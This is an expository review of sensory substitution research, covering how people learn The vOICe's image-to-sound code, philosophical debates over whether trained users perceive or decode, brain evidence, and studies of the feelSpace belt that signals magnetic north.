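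Kim and Zatorre infer that people relied partly on memory of which sound went with which familiar image, but had to apply the code to the new ones. This is good evidence of generalisation. Some of the gain may have come from practice at taking the test, since the comparison group took only two of the tests, and only once. Participants improved most on figures and objects with clearly different shapes, but did not improve significantly at telling apart similar objects, such as two of the same kind.

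They did all this sitting still, with images on a screen as their only feedback. This shows that people can learn the code without using their own movements, though movement may contribute to the impression of an object out in the world.

Kucinkas and colleagues looked for the same kind of learning in 60 sighted adults after less than 30 minutes of training. They divided them into three groups of 20. The first learned the usual mapping. The second learned it with the axes swapped, so that the scan ran from top to bottom and pitch rose from left to right. The third learned an arbitrary mapping, in which each image had its own single tone, unrelated to its shape. Everyone learned six of twelve families of simple black-and-white shapes, where a family was typically one shape in several rotations. They then heard the familiar sounds and about 20 new ones, and chose which of five pictures matched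 each sound, without feedback.

The averages were about 60 per cent correct for familiar sounds and 30 per cent for new ones. But these figures include the arbitrary group, who could not possibly have worked out a new sound. The paper also gives the differences between the groups and finds no sign that the gap between familiar and new sounds varied from one group to another. If that gap was the same in each, the scores were roughly as follows:

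| Mapping | Familiar sounds | New sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 74% | 44% |
| Swapped | 66% | 35% |
| Arbitrary | 41% | 10% |

Both the usual and the swapped group did significantly better on new sounds than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among all five pictures. But whenever the sound was new, three of the pictures were new and two were familiar. Someone who noticed that they had never heard the sound could rule out the familiar pictures and guess among the other three, which would give 33 per cent. They might even have noticed that the right answer always belonged to the larger set of pictures. Kucinkas and colleagues point this out and mark 33 per cent as a more conservative chance level.

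For a claim about generalisation, 33 per cent is the right chance level, because participants can rule out the familiar pictures without knowing the code. The usual group's 44 per cent is then only slightly better than guessing, and the swapped group's 35 per cent is indistinguishable from it.

The arbitrary group's results don't show whether the other two groups ruled out pictures they already knew. The arbitrary group scored well below 20 per cent on new sounds, so they must mostly have picked familiar pictures. But their sounds were single tones, which are hard to tell apart, so they probably couldn't tell which ones were new. A soundscape with a distinctive shape is easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

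The experiment gives suggestive evidence that people can start to generalise after half an hour with the usual mapping, but no good evidence that they can with the swapped one. A test in which all five pictures were new would remove the problem. Kim and Zatorre tested generalisation with images that had not appeared in training, so 20 per cent is a fair chance level for those tests, and their evidence is stronger.

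### Does the mapping have to feel natural?

Most people associate high pitch with high positions and loudness with brightness. The vOICe's code fits both associations, which might make it easier to learn than a code that ignores them. Kucinkas and colleagues conclude that the fit matters little, since the usual and swapped groups didn't differ significantly during or after training.

Stiles and Shimojo (2015), in *Auditory Sensory Substitution is Intuitive and Automatic with Texture Stimuli*, seem to have found the opposite. They played soundscapes to between five and seven people who had no training and did not know how the sounds were made, and asked them to match each sound to one of three images. They did reliably better than chance on 16 of 24 sets of images. Five other people, who had eight hours of training, did so on 18. The untrained scores are striking in themselves, but with groups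 that small, only a large benefit of training would have shown up.

Stiles and Shimojo then altered the code for another eight untrained people. Making dark areas loud reduced accuracy, and so did swapping the axes as Kucinkas and colleagues did. Playing the image from right to left, or putting the high notes at the bottom, did little harm. Reversing the pitches should have broken the link between high pitch and high position, but Stiles and Shimojo think people tolerated it because several of the images looked much the same upside down. If so, the experiment could hardly test that link.

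Swapping the axes may do harm mainly because it turns rhythms into chords, which are harder to judge, rather than because it feels unnatural. With the ordinary code, untrained people got 86 per cent right for patterns of vertical bars and only 22 per cent for horizontal bars, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Vertical bars become a rhythm, and it is easy to hear whether the beats are close together or far apart. Horizontal bars become a chord, and it is very hard to hear how many notes a chord contains. Stiles and Shimojo give a similar explanation, that hearing has finer resolution in time than in pitch. Kucinkas and colleagues used shapes that mostly came in several rotations, so swapping the axes shouldn't have made their set much harder overall, and the two results are compatible.

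Maimon, Wald and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Perceiving depth beyond sight*. Their system speaks the name of an object, such as "bottle", and changes the sound of the word to show where the object is. In the natural version, a higher voice means a higher position, and a quieter, more muffled voice means a greater distance, as with real voices. In the swapped version, pitch signals distance and muffling signals height. Forty people, seven of them blind or visually impaired, pointed to one of nine positions on a board, so guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

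Before any explanation, the natural group got 20 per cent right and the swapped group 10 per cent. After an explanation and about 15 minutes of practice, the scores were 59.5 and 59 per cent, so the natural mapping's early advantage had disappeared. But with 20 people in each group, a lasting advantage of nearly ten points could have gone undetected. The non-significant difference that Kucinkas and colleagues found was also about nine points, in favour of the usual mapping. The safest conclusion is that people can learn an unnatural mapping quickly, but a natural one may keep a small advantage.

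Neither study followed people for more than one session, so they don't show which mapping is better after a year of use. On The vOICe's *Image to Sound Mapping* page, Meijer warns against fitting the code to listeners' existing habits, because the code people prefer at first may not work best in the long run. The bar patterns support his warning, so a designer probably gains more by putting fine detail where hearing is sharpest than by matching listeners' first impressions.

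Which mappings feel natural may also depend on visual experience. In Maimon and colleagues' interviews, only two people called the swapped mapping intuitive, and both were blind. Stiles and Shimojo also tested four blind people, who matched soundscapes to raised patterns they felt. Before training, they got about 45 per cent right, not significantly better than chance. After ten hours, they got 65 per cent for bars and 58 per cent for dots. After training, the two who had lost their sight later in life averaged 71 per cent, and the two born blind averaged 52 per cent. Two people in each group are too few to support a conclusion. But most experiments on natural mappings have used sighted volunteers, and these results are a reason not to assume that the blind people the devices are meant for share sighted people's intuitions.

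### Does the order of training matter?

*Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Moon and colleagues, 2026), the study of structured training mentioned earlier, compared two ways of teaching the same code. Sixty-three blindfolded sighted adults learned 23 basic shapes over two weeks. Each image was 8 by 8 pixels and was played as one second of sound. The control group was taught all 23 shapes from the first session. The structured group started with eight, moved to 16 in the second session and reached 23 in the fourth, with regular reviews and exercises in comparing similar shapes.

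The structured group took 3.8 seconds to give a correct answer after the sound ended, about 25 per cent less than the control group's 5.1 seconds. They also spent less time learning, 53 minutes against 63, although they had slightly more repetitions. Their accuracy during learning was not clearly better, but an earlier report on the same experiment found that they recognised more shapes in the formal tests.

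Moon and colleagues can't say which part of the structured training helped. When they adjusted for how many repetitions people got per minute, the difference in speed shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer significant. A shape also typically came back after about five others in the structured lessons, compared with 23 in the control lessons, so people may have answered faster partly because they had just heard the same sound. The speed measurements therefore don't show whether structured training helps people with new shapes. After about an hour of practice spread over two weeks, even the faster group needed nearly four seconds to name a basic shape from a 64-pixel image.

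## Do trained users perceive the scene, or do they decode a signal?

Bach-y-Rita's group first said that TVSS users see with the skin, and Bach-y-Rita later preferred to say that they see with the brain. Test results alone don't justify either phrase, because someone can get the same score by perceiving a thing or by working out what a buzz or a whistle must mean.

Philosophers and psychologists have defended four main accounts of what trained users experience. On the deference view, experience moves to the sense that the device replaces, so a skilled user of a camera device has something like sight. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan holds this view, as do Hurley and Noë. The philosophers Ned Block and Jesse Prinz defend the dominance view, on which experience stays in the sense that receives the signal. Deroy and Auvray compare using a device to reading, a learned skill that people build on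 top of perception. Auvray and Erik Myin (2009) and Gabriel Arnold and colleagues (2017) have developed a mixed view, on which users have a new kind of experience, or one that draws on several senses.

Farina's *Neither Touch nor Vision* describes the debate between deference and dominance as something like a stalemate. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, researchers are now moving towards agreement on the mixed view.

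### Why mastering a device might change the experience

The deference view rests on sensorimotor theory, which O'Regan and Noë set out in 2001. The theory is meant to explain why activity in one brain region goes with seeing and activity in another with hearing, when nothing in the firing of the nerve cells seems to account for the difference. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë imagine a microscopic visitor to the visual system who could watch all its activity and still not know it had anything to do with sight. They therefore look for the explanation in how the brain, the body and the surroundings interact.

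On this theory, seeing differs from hearing because different sensorimotor contingencies govern the two. When you walk towards a chair, its image on the retina expands, and when you shut your eyes, it disappears. When you walk towards a ticking clock, the sound gets louder, and shutting your eyes makes no difference. People learn to use these laws without being able to state them. O'Regan holds that such laws constitute the quality of an experience, rather than just helping to cause it.

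The signal from a camera device follows some of the laws of sight. In the TVSS, the pattern on the back shifts when the user pans the camera, grows when an object approaches and vanishes when something blocks the view. Ordinary touch doesn't change in these ways. If such laws determine what an experience is like, a user who masters them should have a partly visual experience, even though the signal arrives through the skin. By the same argument, a signal with laws unlike those of any existing sense should produce a kind of experience nobody has had before, which is the reasoning behind devices that signal north.

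The prediction is bold but rather vague. A device with 400 on-off points and no colour shares only some of the laws of sight, and the theory doesn't specify how many it must share before the experience changes. A report that the experience is a little like vision therefore fits the theory, but a report that it is hardly like vision might fit too.

Hurley and Noë also cite as support cases in which a brain area receives input from an unusual source. Sometimes the experience keeps the quality usually linked to that area. After an arm amputation, signals from the face seem to reach the area that used to serve the arm, and some people feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm too. In other cases the experience takes its quality from the new source. People blind from early life use their visual cortex when they read Braille. When researchers disrupted that activity with transcranial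 magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends brief magnetic pulses through the skull, the readers made mistakes and felt that dots were missing or added. The same stimulation had no effect on touch in sighted people.

A device like the TVSS delivers a camera's image to the skin without rerouting any nerves, and *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* extends the idea of deference to cover this. The extension is considerable, because in the Braille case the experience follows the sense organ that receives the signal, the skin, while in the TVSS case it would have to follow the light in front of the camera even though the signal still arrives through the skin.

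Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, accepts that users learn to respond to distant objects much as sighted people do, but denies that this makes their experience visual. We already use touch to sense things that aren't in contact with our bodies. People feel the texture of the ground through a cane and the road surface through a car, and they can use a flame's warmth to judge roughly how far away it is, but none of these experiences is visual. Prinz also asks whether a person born without a sense of smell would begin to smell smoke after learning what a smoke alarm means.

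The alarm is the weakest of these examples, because a defender of sensorimotor theory can answer that an alarm, unlike a smell, doesn't change as you sniff and move about. The flame is harder to dismiss. Its warmth grows as you approach, moves to the other cheek as you turn round, and stops when a screen blocks it, yet it still feels like warmth. Prinz guesses that the devices let people make automatic inferences about where things are. In people who once saw, these inferences may bring up visual images from memory.

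This last point makes the dispute hard to settle by asking users. If a person who lost their sight later in life reports a visual experience, it may come from memory. Reports from people blind from birth would best support the deference view, but Prinz argues that we have little reason to believe them, because these people couldn't recognise an experience as visual.

### What long-term users report

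*Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device* (Ward and Meijer, 2010) describes two blind people who used The vOICe immersively. Both reported detailed visual experiences within months, and these continued to develop for years. Sounds could also evoke images when they weren't wearing the device. Ward and Meijer therefore suggest that the link between sound and image may be an acquired form of synaesthesia, in which input to one sense regularly triggers an experience in another, such as seeing colours on hearing words.

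In slides by Meijer (2013), PF, an American woman who lost her sight late, insisted that The vOICe gave her sight and compared it to "looking at a black and white TV show". She could still perceive a little light through her left eye, which she described as a grey fog, but with the device on she got a definite image in shades of grey. She could therefore compare the two, and she isn't simply mistaking the fog for the effect of the device.

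Both people in Ward and Meijer's study had once been able to see, and Ward and Meijer think their visual experiences probably depend on this. Deroy and Auvray go further and consider the reports compatible with users recalling the colours and textures of familiar objects. A reader may vividly picture a room in a novel, but the picture contains only what the reader has understood from the text or made up. It would be stronger evidence of perception if PF could look over her image and notice a detail she had not already worked out from the sound, but we can't tell from her description whether she could.

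Interpreting the sounds does seem to take less effort over time for some people. *What Blind Users say about The vOICe*, a page on Meijer's website Seeing with Sound, includes an account from a user who stopped concentrating on the changing sounds after a few months. The user reports that shapes then began to form into solid objects without guessing, and that a sense of depth came later. The user's example is walking down their own stairs towards a small table they already knew was there. This is good evidence that the skill came to feel effortless, though the user needed very little from the sound that memory couldn't supply. Meijer also has an obvious reason to publish satisfied users' accounts.

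Deroy and Auvray raise a similar problem about Guarniero's account of the TVSS. He was a philosophy student and hardly a naive subject, yet philosophers have repeatedly relied on this one statement.

Reports from sighted volunteers are more varied. When participants in the acuity study *How well do you see what you hear?* were asked to compare the task to a sense, 30 per cent mentioned something visual, such as picturing the letter E, 19 per cent described it as auditory, and 15 per cent mentioned a general sense of space, which one likened to finding your way in the dark. In *Sensorimotor strategies for recognizing geometrical shapes*, every participant reported hearing sounds. Some recognised each shape from its soundscape as a whole, while others had to search for clues throughout the trial.

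So people who do the same task can have different experiences, or at least describe them differently. This favours the mixed view. But that view allows experience to lean towards hearing, sight or neither, depending on the person and the task, and its weakness is that almost any set of answers will fit it.

### How far the comparison with reading goes

Deroy and Auvray think both sides of the older debate wrongly treat a device as a single channel from a sense organ to a percept, like normal vision, and then argue about which sense it belongs to. They compare using a device to reading instead. A child who learns to read already understands spoken words, and learns a second route to them through the eyes. The letters don't acquire a sound that the eye could detect, but after enough practice the child no longer experiences them as mere shapes and gets the meaning without effort.

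Similarly, a user of The vOICe starts out knowing objects and shapes from touch or earlier sight. Training adds a second route to this knowledge through an artificial code. When users hear a soundscape as a right angle, they apply a concept they already had, and with practice their judgement becomes faster, more accurate and more automatic. Deroy and Auvray intend the comparison mainly for devices with an arbitrary code like this one, and less for the TVSS.

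The comparison with reading explains several things. Like readers, who must learn a code, users of The vOICe usually need an explanation or a good deal of practice. They can recognise a familiar soundscape as a whole or analyse its parts, just as readers can recognise a word as a whole or spell it out. People in Kim and Zatorre's study learned new objects more easily when the objects belonged to familiar categories, as one would expect if the new route leads to knowledge that people already have.

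Stiles and Shimojo's results seem to count against the comparison with reading, because their untrained participants could match many soundscapes to textures, whereas nobody can read an unfamiliar script without training. Deroy and Auvray can allow for this, since some codes are easier to guess than others, and they point out that some children work out part of the alphabet before anyone teaches them. Kucinkas and colleagues found that people could also learn a code with the axes swapped, which fits the comparison because readers can learn almost any script.

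But the comparison also leads Deroy and Auvray to a pessimistic forecast about the technology, and the evidence for it is weaker. They suspect that even better displays will never bring users close to ordinary perception, because users will always be working through a learned code. They note that, unlike sighted people, users of these devices have not been shown to follow several objects at once. Yet someone who saw only a picture as coarse as the ones these devices provide would also struggle to do this. As long as the signal is so poor, we can't tell how much of the limitation comes from the code.

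### When a line on a screen disturbs a sound

In *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021) looked for evidence that doesn't depend on users' descriptions. They used a test modelled on the Stroop task, in which colour words appear in mismatched ink.

Thirty-two sighted adults learned which of four keys to press for each of four soundscapes. The vOICe had produced the sounds from lines at four different slopes, but participants could do the task without knowing this. During most of the test, an irrelevant line appeared on the screen while each sound played. Its slope was either the one the sound represented or one of the other three. Half of the participants then trained with The vOICe for three hours over two days. They matched soundscapes to pictures and, while blindfolded, pointed to a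 black circle and judged the slope of lines through a camera. The other half had no training. Everyone then repeated the key-pressing task.

Before training, the lines made no difference to accuracy. The group that went on to train scored 76.3 per cent when line and sound matched and 76.9 per cent when they didn't. After training, the group scored 92.7 per cent with matching lines, 87.5 per cent with mismatched lines and 92.0 per cent with no line, so mismatched lines had interfered and matching lines had not helped. The untrained group also improved with repetition, but the lines still had no effect on their accuracy.

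Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues conclude that training had engaged processes that hearing shares with vision. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that their results came from a natural association between rising tones and rising lines. People did respond faster when the two went in the same direction, but this was equally true before training.

But the effect is small. Each person had 60 mismatched trials, so a gap of 5.2 percentage points is about three extra mistakes per person. The trained group's change also didn't differ significantly from the untrained group's (p = 0.07), and an effect that is significant in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. This is a promising first result, but with 16 people in each group, the experiment should be repeated with more people.

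Even if the effect is real, it could occur without any visual experience. A trained person who hears a steep rising whistle may think "steep line" as a convenient way to remember which key to press, and a shallow line on the screen would then interfere. The interference need not be automatic either. Participants were told to be accurate rather than fast, so they had time to use this strategy on purpose, and the mismatch affected only their accuracy. The Stroop effect itself comes from reading, so one would expect this kind of interference if, as Deroy and Auvray suggest, using a sensory substitution device resembles reading. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues leave open whether the interference arises in perception or in thought.

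The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much their experience with the device resembled hearing, sight and something like sonar. During training, the average was 4.8 for hearing and between 3 and 4 for the other two. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues take this as support for a mixture of senses. But participants had already rated sight 3.4 before any training, straight after a task that involved looking at lines on a screen. During training, the visual rating was above 4 for matching sounds to pictures and below 3 for the two tasks they did blindfolded. They may simply have rated sight higher when a task gave them something to look at.

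In an earlier study of The vOICe by Auvray, Sylvain Hanneton and O'Regan (2007), blindfolded participants more often called the experience visual when locating objects and auditory when identifying them, according to Deroy and Auvray. In the 2021 study, however, locating objects felt more like sonar. Ratings that change this much with the procedure are weak evidence for any of the four views.

Participants' scores on tests of pitch, loudness, duration and speech in noise correlated strongly with their performance in training (r = 0.70), so skill with the device still depends on hearing. Those with sharper hearing did not show significantly more interference from the lines, but 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate link.

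### What low uptake tells us

Few blind people use these devices. To change that, a 2014 paper cited in the encyclopedia entry, *Is there a future for sensory substitution outside academic laboratories?* by Giulia Elli, Stefania Benetti and Olivier Collignon, recommends more ergonomic designs and training that suits each person's abilities and purposes. Stiles, in a Caltech thesis on the subject, likewise calls the devices' effectiveness for rehabilitation "unfortunately limited".

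Deroy and Auvray treat this as evidence that users decode. Sighted people don't find seeing so tiring that they stop, so if device users perceived the scene, one would expect more of them to keep their devices on. This argument has some merit, and trained people also take several seconds to recognise a letter or a simple shape, which suggests decoding too.

But low uptake has other causes. A tongue display makes it awkward to talk, headphones compete with the sounds that blind people rely on to get around, and a cane already provides much of the same help. Effort alone doesn't show that someone is decoding, either. Following a conversation in a noisy bar takes a lot of effort, and we still hear the words. The effort shows that most users have not reached automaticity, but we can infer little from it about the few who persist for years, who are also the ones who report visual experiences.

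### What happens in the visual cortex

Neither reports nor behaviour has settled the question, so researchers have looked at the brain. Maurice Ptito and colleagues (2005) trained people blind from birth and blindfolded sighted people to judge the orientation of a shape through a tongue display. They chose the tongue because it was equally new to both groups, whereas blind people who read Braille have years of practice with their fingertips. After a week of training, the task activated the visual cortex of the blind participants but not that of the sighted ones.

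Later studies looked at smaller brain areas with known specialities. Amir Amedi and colleagues (2007) studied a region called LOtv, which responds to the shape of objects that people see or feel. In blind and sighted experts with The vOICe, it also responded when they recognised objects from soundscapes. It did not respond when people had merely learned by rote which soundscape went with which object, or when they recognised objects by their typical noises.

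In a 2014 study by Ella Striem-Amit and Amedi, people blind from birth recognised human silhouettes through The vOICe, which activated a brain area that responds strongly to the sight of bodies in sighted people. In similar work, letters presented as soundscapes activated the area that sighted people use for written words. The group concluded that such areas specialise in a task, such as finding the form of a body, and will perform it with input from any sense.

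The contrast in Amedi's study is good evidence that the experts extracted shape from the sound and were not just remembering pairs, which supports the behavioural evidence of generalisation. But it doesn't show that they had a visual experience. LOtv responds to touch in everybody, and feeling a cup in the dark isn't seeing it. If the body area also works with input from any sense, activity there shows only that the person has recognised a body, which we could also learn by asking them.

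Deroy and Auvray point out that activity in the visual cortex of sighted and late-blind people may come from picturing the object after recognising it. This explanation can't easily apply to people blind from birth, who have no visual memories.

Disrupting the visual cortex is a stronger test than recording its activity, because it can show whether the person needs that activity. In a 2009 study, Lotfi Merabet and colleagues applied repeated magnetic pulses to a spot in the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, of one blind user of The vOICe. She became much worse at identifying objects from soundscapes but did no worse on a visual imagery task. So she needed this spot for the skill, and the skill was more than ordinary visual imagery. However, this is one person, and the finding again concerns what she could do rather than how it felt to her.

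Ron Kupers and colleagues came closest to asking about experience directly. They applied TMS to the visual cortex of blind people before and after training with the tongue display. Before training, nobody felt the stimulation on their tongue, but afterwards three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people did.

Training had linked the visual cortex to the tongue, but when researchers stimulated that cortex, people felt sensations on the tongue, not a scene in front of them. This is awkward for a simple version of the deference view. Hurley and Noë could answer that a pulse to the head bears no relation to a user's movements, so nobody should expect it to reproduce the experience of exploring with a camera. That seems fair, but then the brain evidence can't support their view either, and activity in visual cortex clearly doesn't imply visual experience.

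Researchers also dispute whether training or blindness gives the visual cortex a new function. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in *Against cortical reorganisation* (*eLife*, 2023) that it doesn't. They reviewed the classic cases, including blindness, amputation and the rerouting of nerves in newborn animals, and concluded that the brain was strengthening connections and abilities it already had. In their view, researchers mistake this change for a takeover partly because brain maps usually assign each patch of cortex to the input that drives it most and ignore weaker inputs.

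Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny defend the opposite position in a 2024 review, *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. They note that in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to the grammar of sentences, which is nothing like what those areas do in sighted people. They conclude that the connections present at birth limit what an area can become but allow very different outcomes.

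Their example is strong for people born blind. For adults who train with a device for days or months, Makin and Krakauer's account seems more likely, because that is little time for a brain area to change its function. Ron Kupers and Ptito have also suggested that training may unmask an existing ability to handle information from several senses. The phantom arm, one of Hurley and Noë's main examples, is a weaker example if signals from the face never really took over the arm's territory. But knowing which side is right about wiring won't settle what a user experiences, since both accounts are compatible with all four views.

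### Observations that would separate the views

A better interference experiment could use an effect that words and concepts don't produce. After someone stares at a line that leans slightly left, an upright line appears to lean right. Repeatedly reading the words "leaning left" has no such effect. If trained users listened to the soundscape of a leaning line and then saw an upright line as leaning the other way, the sound must have engaged some of the machinery that sight uses for slope. The reading and dominance views would have trouble explaining that result. The experiment would need a second group who only imagined the line, in case imagery alone produces the effect.

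More distinctively, the reading view implies that a device gives access only to what the person can already grasp in another way. Deroy and Auvray knew of no study that had tested users on unfamiliar kinds of things. An experimenter could invent families of solids and have blind users learn to sort them using only The vOICe. If the users could then sort new members of each family by touch, they would have learned something about shape through the device that they did not already know. If they succeeded only when they had handled similar solids beforehand, that would support the comparison with reading.

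A test of sensorimotor theory would have to separate the information a person receives from their mastery of how movement changes it. Froese and Ortiz-Garin nearly did this with their shared wooden bar, but they measured only scores, after little practice. An experimenter could try a similar arrangement with The vOICe and long training, in which one person controls the camera and the other doesn't. The theory implies that the two should then have different experiences, even if their scores are the same. It would be better to compare how strongly each shows the slope illusion than to ask them what they experienced, which would bring back the problems with reports.

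None of this answers Prinz's objection that a person blind from birth can't know whether an experience is visual. One man who lost his sight as an adult has learned to use both a retinal implant and EyeMusic, so he can compare them, but he also remembers ordinary sight. A better case would be someone born blind who became fluent with The vOICe and later gained sight through surgery. If the deference view is right, some of what they then saw should seem familiar, whereas if the dominance view is right, seeing should be as strange to them as to any other newly sighted person.

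## Can adults learn to feel magnetic north?

Sensorimotor theory predicts that a signal that changes with movement in a new way will bring a new kind of experience. Magnetic north is a good test of this because, although many animals sense the Earth's magnetic field, nobody has reliably observed this in humans. Someone who learned to feel north would therefore have no earlier experience of it to draw on, whereas a late-blind user of The vOICe has memories of seeing. Most of the evidence comes from the feelSpace belt, which Peter König's group in Osnabrück has tested in several versions since 2005.

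### How the signal changes as the wearer moves

Because only the motor closest to north vibrates, the wearer feels it at the navel when facing north, at the left hip when facing east, and at the small of the back when facing south. The vibration stays in the same place however far the wearer walks in a straight line. The belt therefore gives a heading but not a position, so it can't guide wearers home unless they know which direction home is.

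A heading is still useful because people who walk without landmarks keep track of where they are by adding up their turns and steps, and their errors add up too. Someone who misjudges five turns by 10 degrees each, always in the same direction, ends up 50 degrees off. A belt with 30 motors has one for every 12 degrees, so with an accurate compass the vibration stays within about 6 degrees of north, whatever mistakes the wearer has made. Newer versions with 16 motors stay within about 11 degrees.

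### The first study

In 2005, Nagel, Carl and colleagues, in *Beyond sensory substitution*, set out to create new sensorimotor contingencies with the belt. The participants wore it for six weeks during all their waking hours. Kärcher and colleagues (2012), in *Sensory augmentation for the blind*, describe the four degrees of learning that the first study distinguished:

- In weak integration, the signal helps with some tasks, but the wearer may have to pay attention to it.
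- In sub-cognitive integration, it helps without attention, much as a practised reader gets the meaning of a word without thinking about the letters.
- In strong integration, the wearer can't help processing it, so a false signal distorts what they perceive. The voice of a ventriloquist seems to come from the puppet in the same way, although everyone knows better.
- In the last case, a new modality, the signal brings an experience with a quality of its own.

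Half of the participants (two of four, by Witzel and colleagues' count) reported a perception they had not known before. Wearers also got better at several navigation tasks. The belt's signal affected the speed of adaptation in nystagmus, a reflex in which a spinning person's eyes drift and jump back. People don't control this reflex deliberately, so Kärcher and colleagues take the effect as a sign of sub-cognitive processing. Witzel and colleagues nevertheless count the study among those that found no evidence of automatic use. Four participants are hardly enough to settle whether wearers use the signal automatically.

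### What nine wearers reported

König's group then ran the seven-week study described earlier, with nine belt wearers and five controls without belts. All the participants spent about an hour and a half a day navigating outdoors and joined a supervised outing each week, such as a treasure hunt. Kaspar and colleagues analysed what the participants said, and König and colleagues analysed the physical measurements.

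The eight wearers who reported a new spatial sense experienced the space around them differently, but no wearer came to perceive a magnetic field. The eight noticed where things were in relation to themselves and to each other, and how buildings and streets lined up with north. This alignment came to seem a feature of the buildings and streets themselves. One wearer said in the sixth week that "space is getting wider and deeper", because landmarks that were out of sight now seemed present.

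DFG's *Erweitertes Sensorium* (2013), a summary of the project for the German Research Foundation, includes two more accounts in German. One wearer described a real feeling for space and said the belt conveyed things too far away to see or hear. Another used to picture maps from above but now found it hard to form such maps and navigated by feel.

These reports differ from those of people with magnets in their fingertips, who feel the field itself. This is expected because a fingertip magnet tugs harder in some places than in others, which lets its wearer explore the field's shape, while the belt's vibration keeps the same strength and changes only in direction. Someone who had mastered the belt might well be aware of places and not of magnetism, just as we normally notice a room and not the light itself. The lack of a magnetic sensation therefore doesn't count against a new percept.

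But it does make a new percept harder to tell from better knowledge. Someone who checked an ordinary compass every few minutes for seven weeks would also learn how the streets run and where the university lies from home, and might say that space had become wider. The controls had no information about north beyond what they could work out, so comparing against them can't separate these possibilities. A third group with hand-held compasses could have helped.

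Weekly ratings partly support the accounts. The wearers rated their agreement with statements about space, such as that they always knew where they were in relation to home, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose by 0.11 points a week, or about two-thirds of a point between the first week and the seventh. The controls' ratings stayed flat, and the difference was significant. However, the wearers' expectations may have affected these ratings too, and the researchers had chosen all the participants partly for being good at observing and describing their experience.

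### Sleep, brain activity and the walk home

König and colleagues expected learning to change the wearers' sleep. Practising a skill tends to lengthen REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur, and to strengthen the brain waves known as sigma activity in other stages. The eight wearers with usable recordings had more REM sleep on the first night of training than on an earlier baseline night (p = 0.037), but the amount was back to baseline by the last week. Sigma activity fell instead of rising. König and colleagues connect the fall with increased sensorimotor processing, citing an earlier study of sensory substitution in which a similar rhythm weakened.

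That explanation came after the result. The baseline was also the first recorded night, and people often sleep badly on their first night in a sleep laboratory, with less REM sleep and more light sleep. The wearers' light sleep did decrease between the two nights. The controls showed no clear change of this kind, which counts against the idea that the wearers were just getting used to the laboratory, but there were only five controls.

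The brain scans are also hard to interpret. In the scanner, participants wore a special version of the belt and found their way back to a starting point in a simple virtual world. After the seven weeks, areas that plan movement were less active, and one touch area no longer responded differently when the belt was on. These changes would fit a skill that had become more efficient. But the change in brain activity over the seven weeks did not differ significantly between wearers and controls. The controls had also been scanned twice and felt the belt in the scanner, so repeating the task may explain the changes.

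In the homing task, an experimenter led participants along curved paths of 19 to 22 metres, and they then had to walk straight back to the start. They also had to remember some numbers, which made it harder to reason out the way back. Before training, the belt's signal made both groups slightly worse. After training, it helped the wearers and still didn't help the controls, but none of these differences was significant. The published analysis therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the DFG summary, which had described a "moderate reduction" in the wearers' errors.

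König and colleagues suggest that the paths were too short. Each walk back took less than a minute, and the balance organs in the inner ear still track turns fairly well over that time, so a compass adds little. This is plausible, though the small groups alone may explain the result. The wearers also may not have learned to use the signal without thinking, and the numbers they had to remember may have interfered.

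### A virtual city with its own north

In 2023, Vincent Schmidt and colleagues tried to remedy these problems in a much larger study, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*. Twenty-seven people wore the belt in daily life for six weeks, for an average of nine hours a day. They then explored a virtual city through a headset in five half-hour sessions, while the belt signalled the city's own north. Twenty-six others explored the city for the same time without a belt or training. Both groups then took four tests. The wearers kept the belt on except when pointing north.

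| Task | Wearers' advantage (difference between medians) |
|---|---|
| Pointing north, belt off | 80° |
| Pointing to a building out of sight | 10° |
| Putting a building back in its place: direction | 8° |
| Putting a building back in its place: distance | 22 metres |
| Putting a building back in its place: which way it faced | 28° |
| Walking to a given building | 44 seconds |

The largest difference is the least informative. The researchers never told the controls where north was, to make sure that nothing else in the city revealed it, and people who point at random are off by 90 degrees on average. The result shows that the wearers learned from the belt where north was in the city and remembered it when the belt was off. This is a real achievement, but they could have learned the same thing with a compass.

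The other advantages are more useful, and 44 seconds is a lot when walking to a building. But individuals varied widely, and the standardised effects were small. The significance tests also treated every answer as independent, although the answers, about 3,000 from each group in the pointing tasks, came from only 53 people. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the reported p-values, mostly below 0.001, make the evidence look stronger than it is.

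The design also can't show what caused the advantages. The wearers had six weeks of practice in paying attention to directions, and they had the belt's information during the tests. They were probably also more committed to the project than people who came only for the virtual city. Participants were not randomly assigned to the groups. The two groups' similar answers about their navigation habits at the start are reassuring, but a questionnaire can't rule out differences in ability or motivation.

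Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude such a bias, but argue from earlier null results that it doesn't fully explain the gains. König's controls had trained for as long as the wearers, and the wearers still showed no significant gain, so practice over several weeks is evidently not enough. In another study, people who explored a virtual city with the belt but without earlier training did not point more accurately than others, so the belt alone isn't enough either. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the gains probably come from combining training, exploration with the belt and testing with the belt.

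This is a reasonable guess, but null results from small studies with different tasks support it only weakly. It would be better to train everyone for six weeks and then let half of them explore the city with the belt switched off. Even a clear advantage for the half with the belt on would show only that the belt had become a useful tool, which doesn't require a new percept.

### Blind wearers

Blind people have more to gain from a constant signal of direction, because they can't correct their course by looking at distant landmarks. Kärcher and colleagues gave the belt for six weeks to a 48-year-old man who had been completely blind for 15 years. He already had an excellent sense of direction and kept his bearings outdoors by feeling the warmth of the sun.

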